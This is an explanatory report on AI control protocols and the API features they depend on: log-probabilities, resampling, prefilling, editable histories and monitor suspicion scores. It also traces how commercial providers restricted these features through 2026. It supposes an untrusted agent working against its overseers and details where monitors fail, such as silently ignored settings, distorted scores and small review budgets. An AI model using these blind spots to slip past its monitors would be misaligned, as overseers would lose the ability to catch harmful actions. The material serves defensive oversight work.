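# The API features that AI control protocols depend on

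## What does a control protocol need from a model's API?

AI control is the part of AI safety research that studies how to get useful work out of a capable AI model without first proving that the model is trustworthy. Its main product is the control protocol, a set of checks meant to keep a deployment safe even if the model is working against its overseers. The checks run in ordinary software outside the model, so they can only use what that software can reach. For most companies, this is an application programming interface (API), which consists of the requests a provider's servers accept and the data they send back. An API affordance is anything the API lets the caller read, set or change. Researchers who test a protocol on a model running on their own machines have nearly every affordance they could want, but customers of a commercial service have fewer, which limits the protocols they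 can run.

Control protocols take their basic idea from ordinary security work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends treating the model much like an untrusted insider, meaning an employee who has real access and may be hostile. Employers manage that risk with restricted permissions, logs, anomaly detection and audits. In a control protocol, the untrusted model does the actual work, and overseers check its actions because they do not assume that its intentions are good. A monitor, which is a second model or a plain program, reads those actions and judges them, usually by giving each one a suspicion score. Human reviewers come last because their time is the scarcest resource.

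In the DeepMind scheme, a cheap monitor reads everything and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable and more expensive monitors. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), a survey of agent safety, describes a similar arrangement in which humans audit the cases with high scores. It also describes a variation in which the monitor rewrites the output instead of flagging it, and another that uses an isolated copy of the untrusted model to monitor work that a weaker, trusted model could not follow.

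The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists four oversight techniques that developers combine: monitoring what models do, reading their written reasoning, testing their behaviour, and probing the activations inside the network. An API customer can monitor actions and run behavioural tests. The large providers return at most summaries of the reasoning. Customers can't probe activations, because that requires the model itself, which only the laboratory has.

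Control protocols differ in their details, but in all of them the overseer combines the same four operations. Scoring an action means having a monitor rate numerically how suspicious it looks. Resampling means asking the untrusted model for more outputs from the same context to see what else it might have done. Substitution means replacing or editing an action before the work goes on. Continuing from a chosen point means going back to an earlier moment, or to the middle of a reply, and letting the model carry on from there.

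### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, part of a longer word, a bracket. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it converts those numbers into probabilities. It then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. This drawing is called sampling. If z_i is the model's number for token i and T is a setting called temperature, the probability of drawing token i is

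p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that after "the tests have" only three tokens are possible, "passed", "failed" and "finished", with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At temperature 2 they become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. As the temperature goes to zero, the software picks "passed" every time.

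A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token. In this example, it is about −0.36 for "passed" and −2.30 for "finished". The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which gets very small. A reply of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Logarithms are convenient because they turn this product into a sum, here roughly −21.

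OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's interfaces to its GPT models, lists fields for nearly every part of the sampling process. The caller can set the temperature from 0 to 2. The top_p field restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, so a value of 0.1 leaves only those that make up the top 10 percent of the probability. The caller can also request the log-probability of each output token and of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. If an output token is outside the top 20, the API returns the placeholder −9999 instead of its log-probability. The n field requests up to 128 replies to the same input. The seed field fixes the random choices made during sampling, but OpenAI has deprecated it and promises only a best effort at repeatable output.

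A model may not accept every field listed on an API's reference page. For example, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to a newer family of models, tells developers to leave out temperature, top_p and the log-probability settings.

An overseer reviewing an action sees only one sample from the model's possible outputs. A model that does something harmful one time in fifty will look harmless in most single samples. The model's log-probabilities would give the overseer some idea of how likely other outputs were, and more samples from the same context would give a rougher idea.

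### What an agent sends and receives

A company with no special arrangement with its AI provider might use a hosted model as a software-maintenance agent, for example to move a codebase to the new version of a library. The job takes 40 steps. At each step the agent requests one action: reading a file, changing a file, running the tests, or executing a shell command. The company's own program checks each request before running it. If the company runs 100 such jobs a day, the agent makes 4,000 requests, and a reviewer with time to read 40 sees one percent of them.

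The overseer's check is possible because the model cannot act by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the loop. The developer's program sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The program runs the tool, then sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool. The overseer checks the tool call after the program receives it and before the program runs it. Checking here is useful even to developers who aren't worried about the model's intentions. OpenAI warns that a model may produce malformed arguments or invent parameters, and advises developers to check the arguments before calling the function.

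The exception is a tool that runs on the provider's machines. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval, tool search and one form of code execution on its own servers, and the caller usually gets the response after those tools have finished. A monitor can then read what happened but can't prevent it. If the model calls one of these tools alongside one of the caller's own, however, the caller does see the call before it runs. A company that wants to check every action before it happens should therefore give its agent only tools that run on the company's own machines, as the company in this example does.

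The request that the company sends at step 17 begins with the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions. OpenAI's newer models take these as a "developer message". Next is the tool list, which gives each tool's name, description and argument format. The model never receives the code behind the tools, so the company can put a check in that code without telling the model. The messages come last, starting with the user's task and followed by the 16 earlier steps in order, each with a tool call and its result. An identifier in the call links it to its result, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains, which matters when the model makes several calls at once. The full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results is the agent's trajectory.

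The last part is the reasoning block. Current models usually work through a problem in hidden text before they act, and the API returns a record of that text for the caller to send back on later turns. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the readable part of this record is at best a summary written by a different model, and on many recent models it is empty unless the caller asks for it. The full reasoning is in an encrypted field called a signature. Anthropic's server decrypts this field when the caller sends the block back, and ignores any text the caller has added to the empty readable part. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models describes much the same design, with encrypted reasoning items, an optional summary, and no access to the raw text.

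The company wrote the system prompt, the tool list, the task and the tool results, and it can put anything it likes there. The model wrote the assistant messages and the tool calls, but the company's program sends them back as ordinary text each time, so in principle it could send something else. The reasoning block is the only part that the company sends back without being able to read or rewrite it. The company also can't leave it out partway through a turn. Anthropic counts a whole chain of tool calls as one turn of the model, so all 40 steps of the maintenance job may be a single turn, and the caller has to return the reasoning blocks within that turn complete and unmodified.

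### Who keeps the conversation

A model has no memory between requests. In the simplest kind of API, the server doesn't store the conversation either, so the caller resends all of it every time. The request at step 18 then contains everything from steps 1 to 17. This lets the company control the trajectory. Its program can stop at step 12, send the first 12 steps twice to get two different continuations, or change a line before sending.

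The alternative is to let the provider store the conversation. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes two ways to do this: the caller can create a lasting conversation object, or send only the new input with the identifier of the previous response. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, but this limit doesn't apply to items in a conversation object. A caller can branch off from a stored response for as long as it remains available. But the response's identifier refers to the history as it stood at that point, so a company that wants the model to see a different history has to send that history in full. OpenAI bills all earlier input tokens in the chain even when it stores the conversation.

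Resending is thus the better fit for control, and some protocols are hard to imagine without it. However, reasoning blocks now limit how freely the caller can edit the history. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI drops reasoning items if the history before them has been edited, and warns that answers may get worse. Anthropic runs a similar check on its newest models and may reject the request outright. Both designs favour an append-only history, in which the caller adds new turns and leaves earlier ones unchanged.

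### Which model has to cooperate

The four operations make very different demands, and they make them on different models.

| Operation | What the monitor's API must offer | What the untrusted model's API must offer |
|---|---|---|
| Score an action | Log-probabilities for a graded score; plain text for a coarser one | The action in readable form, before it runs |
| Sample again | Nothing extra | The same context accepted a second time, and some randomness in the output |
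| Replace or edit an action | Nothing extra, unless the monitor writes the replacement | A history containing an action that the model did not write |
| Continue from a chosen point | Nothing extra | A shortened history; prefilling, if the point lies inside a reply |

Suppose that at step 17 the agent proposes a shell command that installs a package from a web address that no earlier step mentioned. The company's program shows the command and the trajectory to a monitor, asks whether this looks suspicious, and reads the probability the monitor assigns to the token "yes". A yes-or-no answer would be much less useful, because the company needs to rank requests for review. If the monitor answered "yes" to 300 of the day's 4,000 requests, the reviewer, who has time for only 40, would have no way to choose among them.

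This procedure doesn't use the untrusted model's log-probabilities, so the score is unaffected if the provider withholds them. The company can also choose any model as its monitor, including an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. An article that the technical publisher O'Reilly reprinted from the newsletter *Asimov's Addendum* argues that log-probabilities, prefilling and editable messages come with the way language models work, and that a provider who leaves them out of an API has made a policy choice. A company that runs an open-weight monitor can decide for itself whether to make these features available.

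To learn what else the agent might have done at step 17, the company has to resample the same model, because another model's samples would only show what that other model might do. The untrusted model's API must accept the first 16 steps again, including the reasoning blocks, and must not return the same answer each time. If nine of ten new samples install the package from the company's own server and the original command didn't, the original looks unusual and should be reviewed, though it could still be an honest mistake.

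The company can block the command through any API that leaves execution to the caller. The company writes the tool results, so it can return an error message instead of running the command. To substitute a safer installation command, the company runs that one instead, and its next request presents it as the command the model proposed. This also requires the API to accept a tool call that the model never made, possibly right after a sealed reasoning block in which the model planned the original command.

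Going back to an earlier step requires less from the API than rewriting one. If the company cuts the trajectory off after step 12 and asks for a new step 13, the history before each remaining reasoning block is unchanged. OpenAI states that deleting whole items does not by itself cause it to drop reasoning, provided the remaining items stay unedited. Starting from the middle of a reply is harder because it requires prefilling, which means supplying the beginning of the model's reply so that it continues from there. Anthropic, for one, rejects prefilling on its recent models.

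In the variation where the monitor is a copy of the untrusted model, the company gets both the suspicion scores and its agent's actions through the same API. If that API returns no log-probabilities, the monitor has to write its score out as text.

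## Which commercial APIs expose these controls at the end of 2026?

The strongest models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell at the end of 2026 don't return log-probabilities or let the caller change the temperature. Some other OpenAI models still offer both controls, but only with reasoning switched off. Anthropic has withdrawn prefilling, and OpenAI's reference page doesn't describe such a feature. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines keeps all of these controls.

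The table gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules as of October to early December 2026. The Gemini entry is older and describes a model released in February. "Default only" means the server returns an error for any other value. "Not documented" means the provider's pages describe no such feature. "No bar documented" means those pages don't rule out the feature for that model. "Not checked" means there is no evidence either way.

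| Model | Log-probabilities | Temperature | Seed | Several samples per request | Prefilling | Forced tool choice | Readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | No | No | Not checked | Not checked | Not documented | Not checked | Summary |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | Deprecated | Up to 128, without tools | Not documented | No bar documented | Summary |
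| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra | With reasoning off | With reasoning off | Deprecated | Up to 128, without tools | Not documented | No bar documented | Summary |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | With reasoning off | With reasoning off | Deprecated | Up to 128; with tools, only with reasoning off | Not documented | No bar documented | Summary |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | Default only | Not documented | Not documented | Refused | Refused | Summary |
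| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Default only | Not documented | Not documented | Refused | Refused | Summary |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | Default only | Not documented | Not documented | Not checked | Refused | Summary |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | No | Default only | Not documented | Not documented | Refused | No bar documented | Summary |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
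| Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | No | Default only | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek; Microsoft and Google Cloud as resellers | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full text |

### OpenAI ties two controls to reasoning effort

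Reasoning effort is a setting for how much hidden reasoning a model does before it replies. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", and the usual default is "medium". According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers have to remove temperature, top_p and the log-probability settings from any request whose effort is not "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in that guide, and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol don't.

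An upgrade can therefore break a monitor. Suppose the company with the software-maintenance agent uses GPT-6 Sol as its monitor, with effort set to "none", and ranks the agent's actions by the probability of the token "yes". For GPT-6.1 Sol, the guide's replacement for "none" is "low", and the API doesn't return log-probabilities at that setting. To keep ranking actions this way, the company would have to stay on the older model or switch to Terra or Luna.

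A company could run its agent on Astra and its monitor on Luna, which would judge each action without hidden reasoning. A copy of Astra could not do this. Luna could still write an argument in its visible reply before giving a verdict, but the probability of "yes" would then depend partly on which argument it wrote.

Even where OpenAI returns log-probabilities, they may not cover tool calls, the part of the output that an overseer cares about most. The reference page for Chat Completions, the older of OpenAI's two main interfaces, lists log-probabilities for the tokens in a message's content and for those in a refusal. Tool calls come back in a separate field, for which the page describes no log-probabilities. If they have none, an overseer can't tell from the response how likely the model was to write a particular shell command in a tool call. A possible workaround is to have the agent write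 its commands as ordinary text, which the deploying company's program then extracts and runs.

The choice of interface also affects resampling. The n field and the seed belong to Chat Completions, but Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra can call tools only through the newer interface, Responses. To see ten alternatives to the action an agent built on one of these models took at step 17, the company can't use the n field but can send the same request ten times. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do accept tools in Chat Completions if the effort is "none". At that setting, the overseer of an agent built on Luna, which OpenAI recommends for focused, high-volume tasks, has more controls than the overseer of an agent built on Astra.

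Along with the seed, OpenAI has deprecated the system fingerprint, an identifier in the response for the server configuration that produced it. When a repeated request gave a different answer, callers could compare fingerprints to see whether a change at OpenAI's end might explain the difference. Without the fingerprint, they will find it harder to identify the cause.

The reference page describes a feature called Predicted Outputs, which resembles prefilling. It lets the caller send text that the reply is likely to contain, such as a file in which the model will change only a few lines. The reply arrives faster if the model generates matching tokens, but the model can still write something else, so the feature doesn't set the beginning of the reply. The caller can also include earlier assistant messages in a request, but the page describes no way to have the model continue an unfinished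 one.

The reference page does list forced tool choice, which lets the caller require the model to call either any tool or a specific one. The GPT-6 guide doesn't include this among the settings to remove. The page also lists logit_bias, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to the model's score for a chosen token before sampling. Values at the extremes can ban a token or make it the only possible output, so logit_bias could be used to restrict a monitor's answers to "yes" or "no". Not every model accepts every listed field, so a company should test this on the model it plans to use.

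### Anthropic's refusals hold with reasoning on or off

Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, has every restriction that Anthropic introduced over the year. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that prefilling and forcing a tool call both return errors, and that developers should omit temperature, top_p and top_k. Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities but is open only to verified organizations, follows the same rules, so verification doesn't restore the controls.

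Opus 5.5 probably rejects prefilling and non-default sampling settings, because its predecessor, Opus 5, rejects both and the guide mentions no change in either when it compares Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.2. The guide says explicitly that Opus 5.5 rejects forced tool calls. The temperature entry for Sonnet 5.5 is also inferred, because Sonnet 5 rejects non-default values and Anthropic did not announce that Sonnet 5.5 would restore them.

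Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 return an error if a request sets temperature, top_p or top_k to anything but its default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). This happens even with reasoning off, which Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* says is how both models run unless the caller asks them to reason. Some OpenAI models, by contrast, accept changes to sampling settings when reasoning is off.

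The default temperature of 1 is adequate for resampling, but the overseer can't raise it to bring out unlikely outputs. In the earlier example, the model wrote "finished" with probability 0.10 at temperature 1 and 0.20 at temperature 2. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing that word at least once, the overseer would need 29 samples at temperature 1 and 14 at temperature 2. The overseer also can't lower the temperature of a Claude monitor to make its verdicts more consistent.

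Anthropic recommends replacing prefilling with instructions in the system prompt. In place of forced tool choice, it recommends leaving the choice to the model, naming the tool in the instructions, and turning on strict tool use, which makes the arguments of any call fit the developer's format. If a particular call is essential, the developer can use a system message after the latest user turn to tell the model to open its reply with that call.

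These substitutes should work well enough for ordinary software, but they are weaker than the features they replace when the model is untrusted. The server enforced a forced tool call or a prefilled opening, whereas an instruction works only if the model follows it, which a control protocol can't assume. The overseer's program therefore has to handle a reply that lacks the required call, for example by not continuing until the model makes it.

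A monitor on Fable 5.2 is in a better position. Developers often force a tool call only to get an answer in a fixed form, such as a suspicion score between 0 and 100. They can use JSON outputs for this instead, a feature that makes the reply match a format they specify. Organizations that manage their own encryption keys can't use JSON outputs on Fable 5.2, so they have to check the format in their own code. Developers can still forbid tools on any request, so an overseer can ask the agent to explain its last step and be sure it won't act while explaining.

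Older Claude models accept more of these controls. Fable 5 and Opus 5 still accept forced tool calls. Sonnet 4.6 evidently still accepts a changed temperature, since Anthropic warned in November that text from such requests might lack its watermark. Haiku 4.5 accepts both prefilling and sampling settings, and Anthropic warned in its October notes on Haiku 5.5 that code relying on either can break after the upgrade. But Anthropic retires old models quickly. It gave two months' notice that it would retire Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, fourteen months after launch. A protocol that depends on an old model's features therefore needs a plan for that model's retirement.

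Developers can check for some of these controls automatically. Since March, Anthropic's API has returned a list of capabilities for each model, and in October the company added fields for the available reasoning modes and server-side tools. An overseer's software could read this list at startup and stop if the model lacks something the protocol needs. For any control not on the list, the software can send a test request and check for an error.

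### Google, the resellers and self-hosted models

The evidence on Google comes from Yu-Chung Hsiao, a Cisco researcher who recorded which models returned log-probabilities while comparing scoring methods. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025, as returning up to 20 alternatives per token, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, as returning none. The paper's main text dates the withdrawal to 3.1 Pro, but its supplement dates it to the previous release, Gemini 3.0 Pro, in November 2025. Hsiao tested no Gemini model after 3.1 Pro, so Google may have restored log-probabilities since.

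Hsiao also reports that no Claude model has ever returned log-probabilities. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned them, o1 and GPT-5 did not, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did so only in some configurations. In Hsiao's account, GPT is the only one of the three families whose log-probabilities were available across several releases.

Buying a model through a cloud company doesn't necessarily restore the controls. AWS's product page for Amazon Bedrock, *Claude Fable 5.1*, lists almost the same limits as Anthropic's own: users can set temperature only to 1.0 or top_p only to 0.99, but not both, and can't set top_k. Some details do differ between resellers. For example, Fable 5.2 on Bedrock still accepts an older version of the computer-use tool that doesn't work with the model on any other platform. Anthropic notes such exceptions for each platform, but lists none for its rules on prefilling,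 sampling settings and forced tool calls.

Resellers may be more useful for keeping access to old models. Anthropic retired Haiku 3.5 from its own API in February 2026, but the model remained available on Bedrock and Google Cloud. It dates from 2024, before any of the restrictions on Claude described here. Amazon also promises not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 1, 2027.

A company that runs an open-weight model itself can log token probabilities, since the software that draws each token has them in memory. It can also change the temperature, write the first words of the reply, or block every token that wouldn't begin a tool call. If the model reasons before it answers, the company can read all of that text. How easy this is depends on the serving software. Hsiao counts OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Large 3 as open-weight, so a company can run some OpenAI and Mistral models without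 being bound by either provider's API.

### Parameters that the server accepts and ignores

A server that accepts a setting and does nothing with it is worse than one that returns an error, because the overseer may not notice that the control is missing. How common this is across commercial APIs is unknown, but there is one small test. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user tried five combinations of settings on each of four models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. Thirteen of the 20 attempts worked, and three produced server errors. In the other four, one for each model, the user had set the number of alternatives but had not asked for log-probabilities in a second field, and the server reported success but returned no log-probabilities.

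The three errors arose when the user requested two or more alternatives per token from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.4. The error messages that others in the thread quoted were misleading. They described a fault on OpenAI's side and suggested trying again, so a program that followed this advice would have kept retrying a request that always failed. A later post reports that GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 alternatives while its smaller version still failed. Hsiao gives the maximum for GPT-5.4 as five. The behaviour probably changed between tests, so a company that tested it only once would soon have had outdated results.

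An ignored temperature setting is much harder to notice than missing log-probabilities, which leave an empty field. One participant in the same thread observed that GPT-5.1 and later models had stopped rejecting temperature and top_p, but couldn't tell whether OpenAI now applied the values or silently dropped them. The test counted temperature 0 as working, but it showed only that the server didn't return an error.

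A company can check whether the server applies its temperature setting by repeating a prompt to which the model gives varied answers. Suppose the model writes "passed" 70 percent of the time at the default temperature. If the server applies a temperature of zero, 20 requests should almost always produce "passed" 20 times. If it ignores the setting, the probability of 20 identical answers is 0.7 to the power of 20, or less than one in a thousand. The test takes only 20 requests, and the company should repeat it whenever it changes models.

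Anthropic's API has a documented case of the same problem with reasoning blocks. If a request contains a block that the current model can't read, or one that an unrelated account produced with Fable 5.2, Anthropic removes the block and processes the request anyway. The response looks normal, but the model has answered without that reasoning. Callers can get a list of the dropped blocks only if they add a special header to the request. An overseer who resamples an agent's action without the header could unknowingly compare answers from two different contexts.

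### How the controls disappeared

On Hsiao's list of OpenAI releases, the earliest model without log-probabilities is o1, from December 2024. The Claude entries below come mainly from Anthropic's release notes.

| Date | Model or product | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | No log-probabilities |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | A summary replaces the full text of the reasoning |
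| August 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5 | No log-probabilities, after GPT-4.1 had offered them |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Callers may set temperature or top_p, but not both |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | No log-probabilities, according to Hsiao's supplement |
| December 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5.2 | Log-probabilities only in some configurations |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No prefilling |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Sampling settings fixed at their defaults; reasoning summary empty unless requested |
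| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Sampling settings fixed at their defaults |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's Python library, version 1.0 | Temperature, top_p and top_k removed from the methods for sending messages |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | No forced tool choice |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Prefilling and sampling settings refused, unlike on Haiku 4.5 |
| By November 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No "none" setting for effort, hence no log-probabilities or temperature |

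Providers sometimes expanded or restored a control before removing it. In January 2025, Anthropic extended prefilling to requests with tools, which made it useful for agents, but thirteen months later it launched Opus 4.6 without prefilling. OpenAI dropped log-probabilities with o1, restored them in GPT-4.1, dropped them again in GPT-5, and restored them in GPT-5.1, as users on the forum found. Anthropic also extended its restriction on combining temperature and top_p to a second line of models before the full ban, telling developers moving from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 to choose one or the other.

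Except for the one to the Python library, every change in the table came with a new model and did not affect existing models. Customers lost a control when they upgraded, or when the provider retired the last model that had it. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Fable 5.1 shows the usual pattern. Fable 5 already rejected prefilling, and Fable 5.1 also rejects forced tool calls.

The next such loss is due on January 14, 2027, the date OpenAI has announced for shutting down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Both models returned up to 20 alternatives per token in Hsiao's tests. After the shutdown, customers who want log-probabilities from OpenAI will have to use models that offer them only in some configurations, such as GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off.

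## How do token probabilities become a suspicion score?

An overseer who can read a monitor's log-probabilities can see how close the monitor came to giving the opposite answer. Suppose the company asks its monitor whether the installation command from step 17 is suspicious, yes or no. Several tokens mean yes, since "Yes", "yes" and "YES" are usually separate tokens. The company's program adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean yes, does the same for no, and computes

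s = P_yes / (P_yes + P_no)

If the API returns log-probabilities of −1.20 for "Yes", −2.81 for "yes", −0.62 for "No" and −3.00 for "no", exponentiating gives probabilities of 0.30, 0.06, 0.54 and 0.05. Adding the two spellings of each answer gives a P_yes of 0.36 and a P_no of 0.59, so the score is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.59) = 0.38. The monitor's written answer would most likely be "no", but if it scores ordinary commands at around 0.01, a score of 0.38 ranks this command among the day's most suspicious.

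*Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) uses the same formula outside AI control, to get graded answers from medical models about whether a clinical finding is present.

Dividing by P_yes + P_no leaves out every other token, so the score is not the model's probability of answering yes, as *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) points out. A monitor about to refuse the question might give a probability of 0.96 to the token "I" and 0.02 each to "yes" and "no". The formula turns this into a score of 0.5, which would send a harmless action to the front of the queue. The company should also record P_yes + P_no and treat a low total as a failed reading.

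A model may also be biased toward one answer token, whatever that token means. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) handles this by using A and B as answers and randomly choosing which one means "true". That makes sense for measuring a model's average accuracy, but it could distort a ranking. If the monitor's bias is about equally strong for every action, a fixed assignment of the letters shifts all the scores in the same direction without changing their order, while a random one would raise some scores and lower others. To remove the bias, a company should ask about each action with both assignments and average the results.

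### Ratings instead of yes or no

The same idea works when the monitor gives a rating. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, had GPT models rate summaries and dialogue replies, mostly from 1 to 5. The models nearly always wrote whole numbers, even when the prompt asked for decimals, and often one number dominated. The researchers therefore took the expected value, which multiplies each possible rating by its probability and adds up the results:

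score = Σ_i p(s_i) × s_i

Suppose a monitor gives one action a 70 percent chance of a rating of 2 and a 30 percent chance of a 1. It gives another action a 60 percent chance of a 2, 30 percent of a 3 and 10 percent of a 4. The monitor would most likely write 2 for both, but the expected ratings are 1.7 and 2.5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also divides by the total probability of the rating tokens, for the same reason as in the yes-or-no formula.

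The gains in the original study were modest. On summaries that people had also rated, the average Spearman correlation with the human ratings, a measure of how well two rankings agree, rose from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement, fell for GPT-4, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how that measure handles ties. GPT-4 didn't return log-probabilities at the time, so they estimated its probabilities from 20 sampled answers.

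### Ties and the review budget

A monitor that flags every action with a suspicion score above some threshold can be described by two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful actions it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarizes in one number how well the scores rank harmful actions above harmless ones.

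The AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with half credit for ties. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) gives the formula for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. For a monitor it becomes

AUROC = (1 / (n_h × n_b)) Σ_i Σ_j [ 1{s_i > s_j} + ½ × 1{s_i = s_j} ]

where i runs over the n_h harmful actions, j runs over the n_b harmless ones, and 1{...} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Perfect separation gives 1, and a random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

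Ties matter because reviewers can check only a few actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions, reviewers can check 10, and the monitor writes its score as a whole number from 1 to 10. If 40 actions share the top score, reviewers pick 10 of them at random, so they have a 25 percent chance of checking a given harmful action in that group. If three actions score 10 and the harmful one is among 40 that score 9, reviewers have only seven checks left for those 40, and the chance falls to 17.5 percent.

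A continuous score would rank the 40 actions, but this helps only if small differences in score reflect real differences in how suspicious the actions are. If the differences are noise, the harmful action still has a 25 percent chance of ranking in the top ten.

A yes-or-no verdict is the extreme case, with only two possible scores and very large ties. Its AUROC is ½ × (1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate). Suppose four of the day's 4,000 requests were harmful, and the monitor that flagged 300 requests caught all four. Its true-positive rate is 100 percent and its false-positive rate is 7.4 percent, which gives a high AUROC of 0.96. But a reviewer who checks 40 of the 300 flagged requests at random will find, on average, only about 0.5 harmful requests.

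### How well the score ranks mistakes

How much a monitor gains from a continuous score depends on how much information its probabilities carry. The most direct evidence comes from *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), which tested three small open-weight models on two standard collections of math problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and the harder MATH. Each model solved the problems, then saw each of its finished solutions and answered YES or NO to whether it was correct. Gulati and Wunder computed the score as above, except that a high score meant a correct answer, so a reviewer would start with the lowest scores.

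They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations during the same judgment. API customers can't build one, but it gives an idea of how much information the token probabilities miss.

The table compares the performance of the token-probability score with that of the yes-or-no verdicts. Reviewing 5 percent of the answers at random would catch 5 percent of the errors. The last column gives the most that any ranking could catch, which is low where errors greatly outnumber the answers reviewed.

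| Model and problems | Wrong answers | AUROC, yes-or-no verdict | AUROC, token probabilities | Errors caught at 5% review, token probabilities | Most possible at 5% review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.703 | 0.848 | 26.3% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.582 | 0.873 | 30.8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.545 | 0.697 | 12.0% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 0.602 | 0.822 | 20.0% | 27% |
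| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 0.614 | 0.848 | 15.7% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 0.522 | 0.696 | 8.0% | 10% |

Using the probabilities instead of the verdict raised the AUROC in all six cases, by 0.145 to 0.291. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K. In its verdicts, Qwen2.5 rejected wrong answers only 16 percentage points more often than right ones, but its probabilities ranked the answers better than any other model's did.

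The same case shows why a good AUROC is not enough. The probe's AUROC was slightly lower than that of the token probabilities, 0.858 against 0.873, a difference too small to be conclusive. At 5 percent review, however, the probe caught 40.2 percent of the errors and the token probabilities only 30.8 percent. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate π,

average share of errors caught over all review budgets = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

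so the AUROC counts performance at an 80 percent budget as heavily as performance at 5 percent. For Qwen2.5's token probabilities on GSM8K, the average is 84 percent, almost three times what they achieved at the 5 percent budget.

The problem gets worse as the budget shrinks. Suppose one of 1,000 actions is harmful and ten harmless ones score higher. The harmful action outranks 989 of the 999 harmless ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.99, but reviewers who check the top ten will miss it. An overseer should therefore measure the share of harmful actions the monitor catches at the planned budget. When harmful actions are rare and reviewers can check one action in a hundred, this means measuring at false-positive rates of about 1 percent or less.

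It isn't clear how far these results carry over to control. The models were small, they judged only mathematics, and their errors were unintentional. Gulati and Wunder explicitly exclude manipulation of the answers or the scores, which a control protocol has to plan for. The comparison between verdicts and probabilities probably generalizes better than the percentages, because turning a score into a verdict discards information in any domain.

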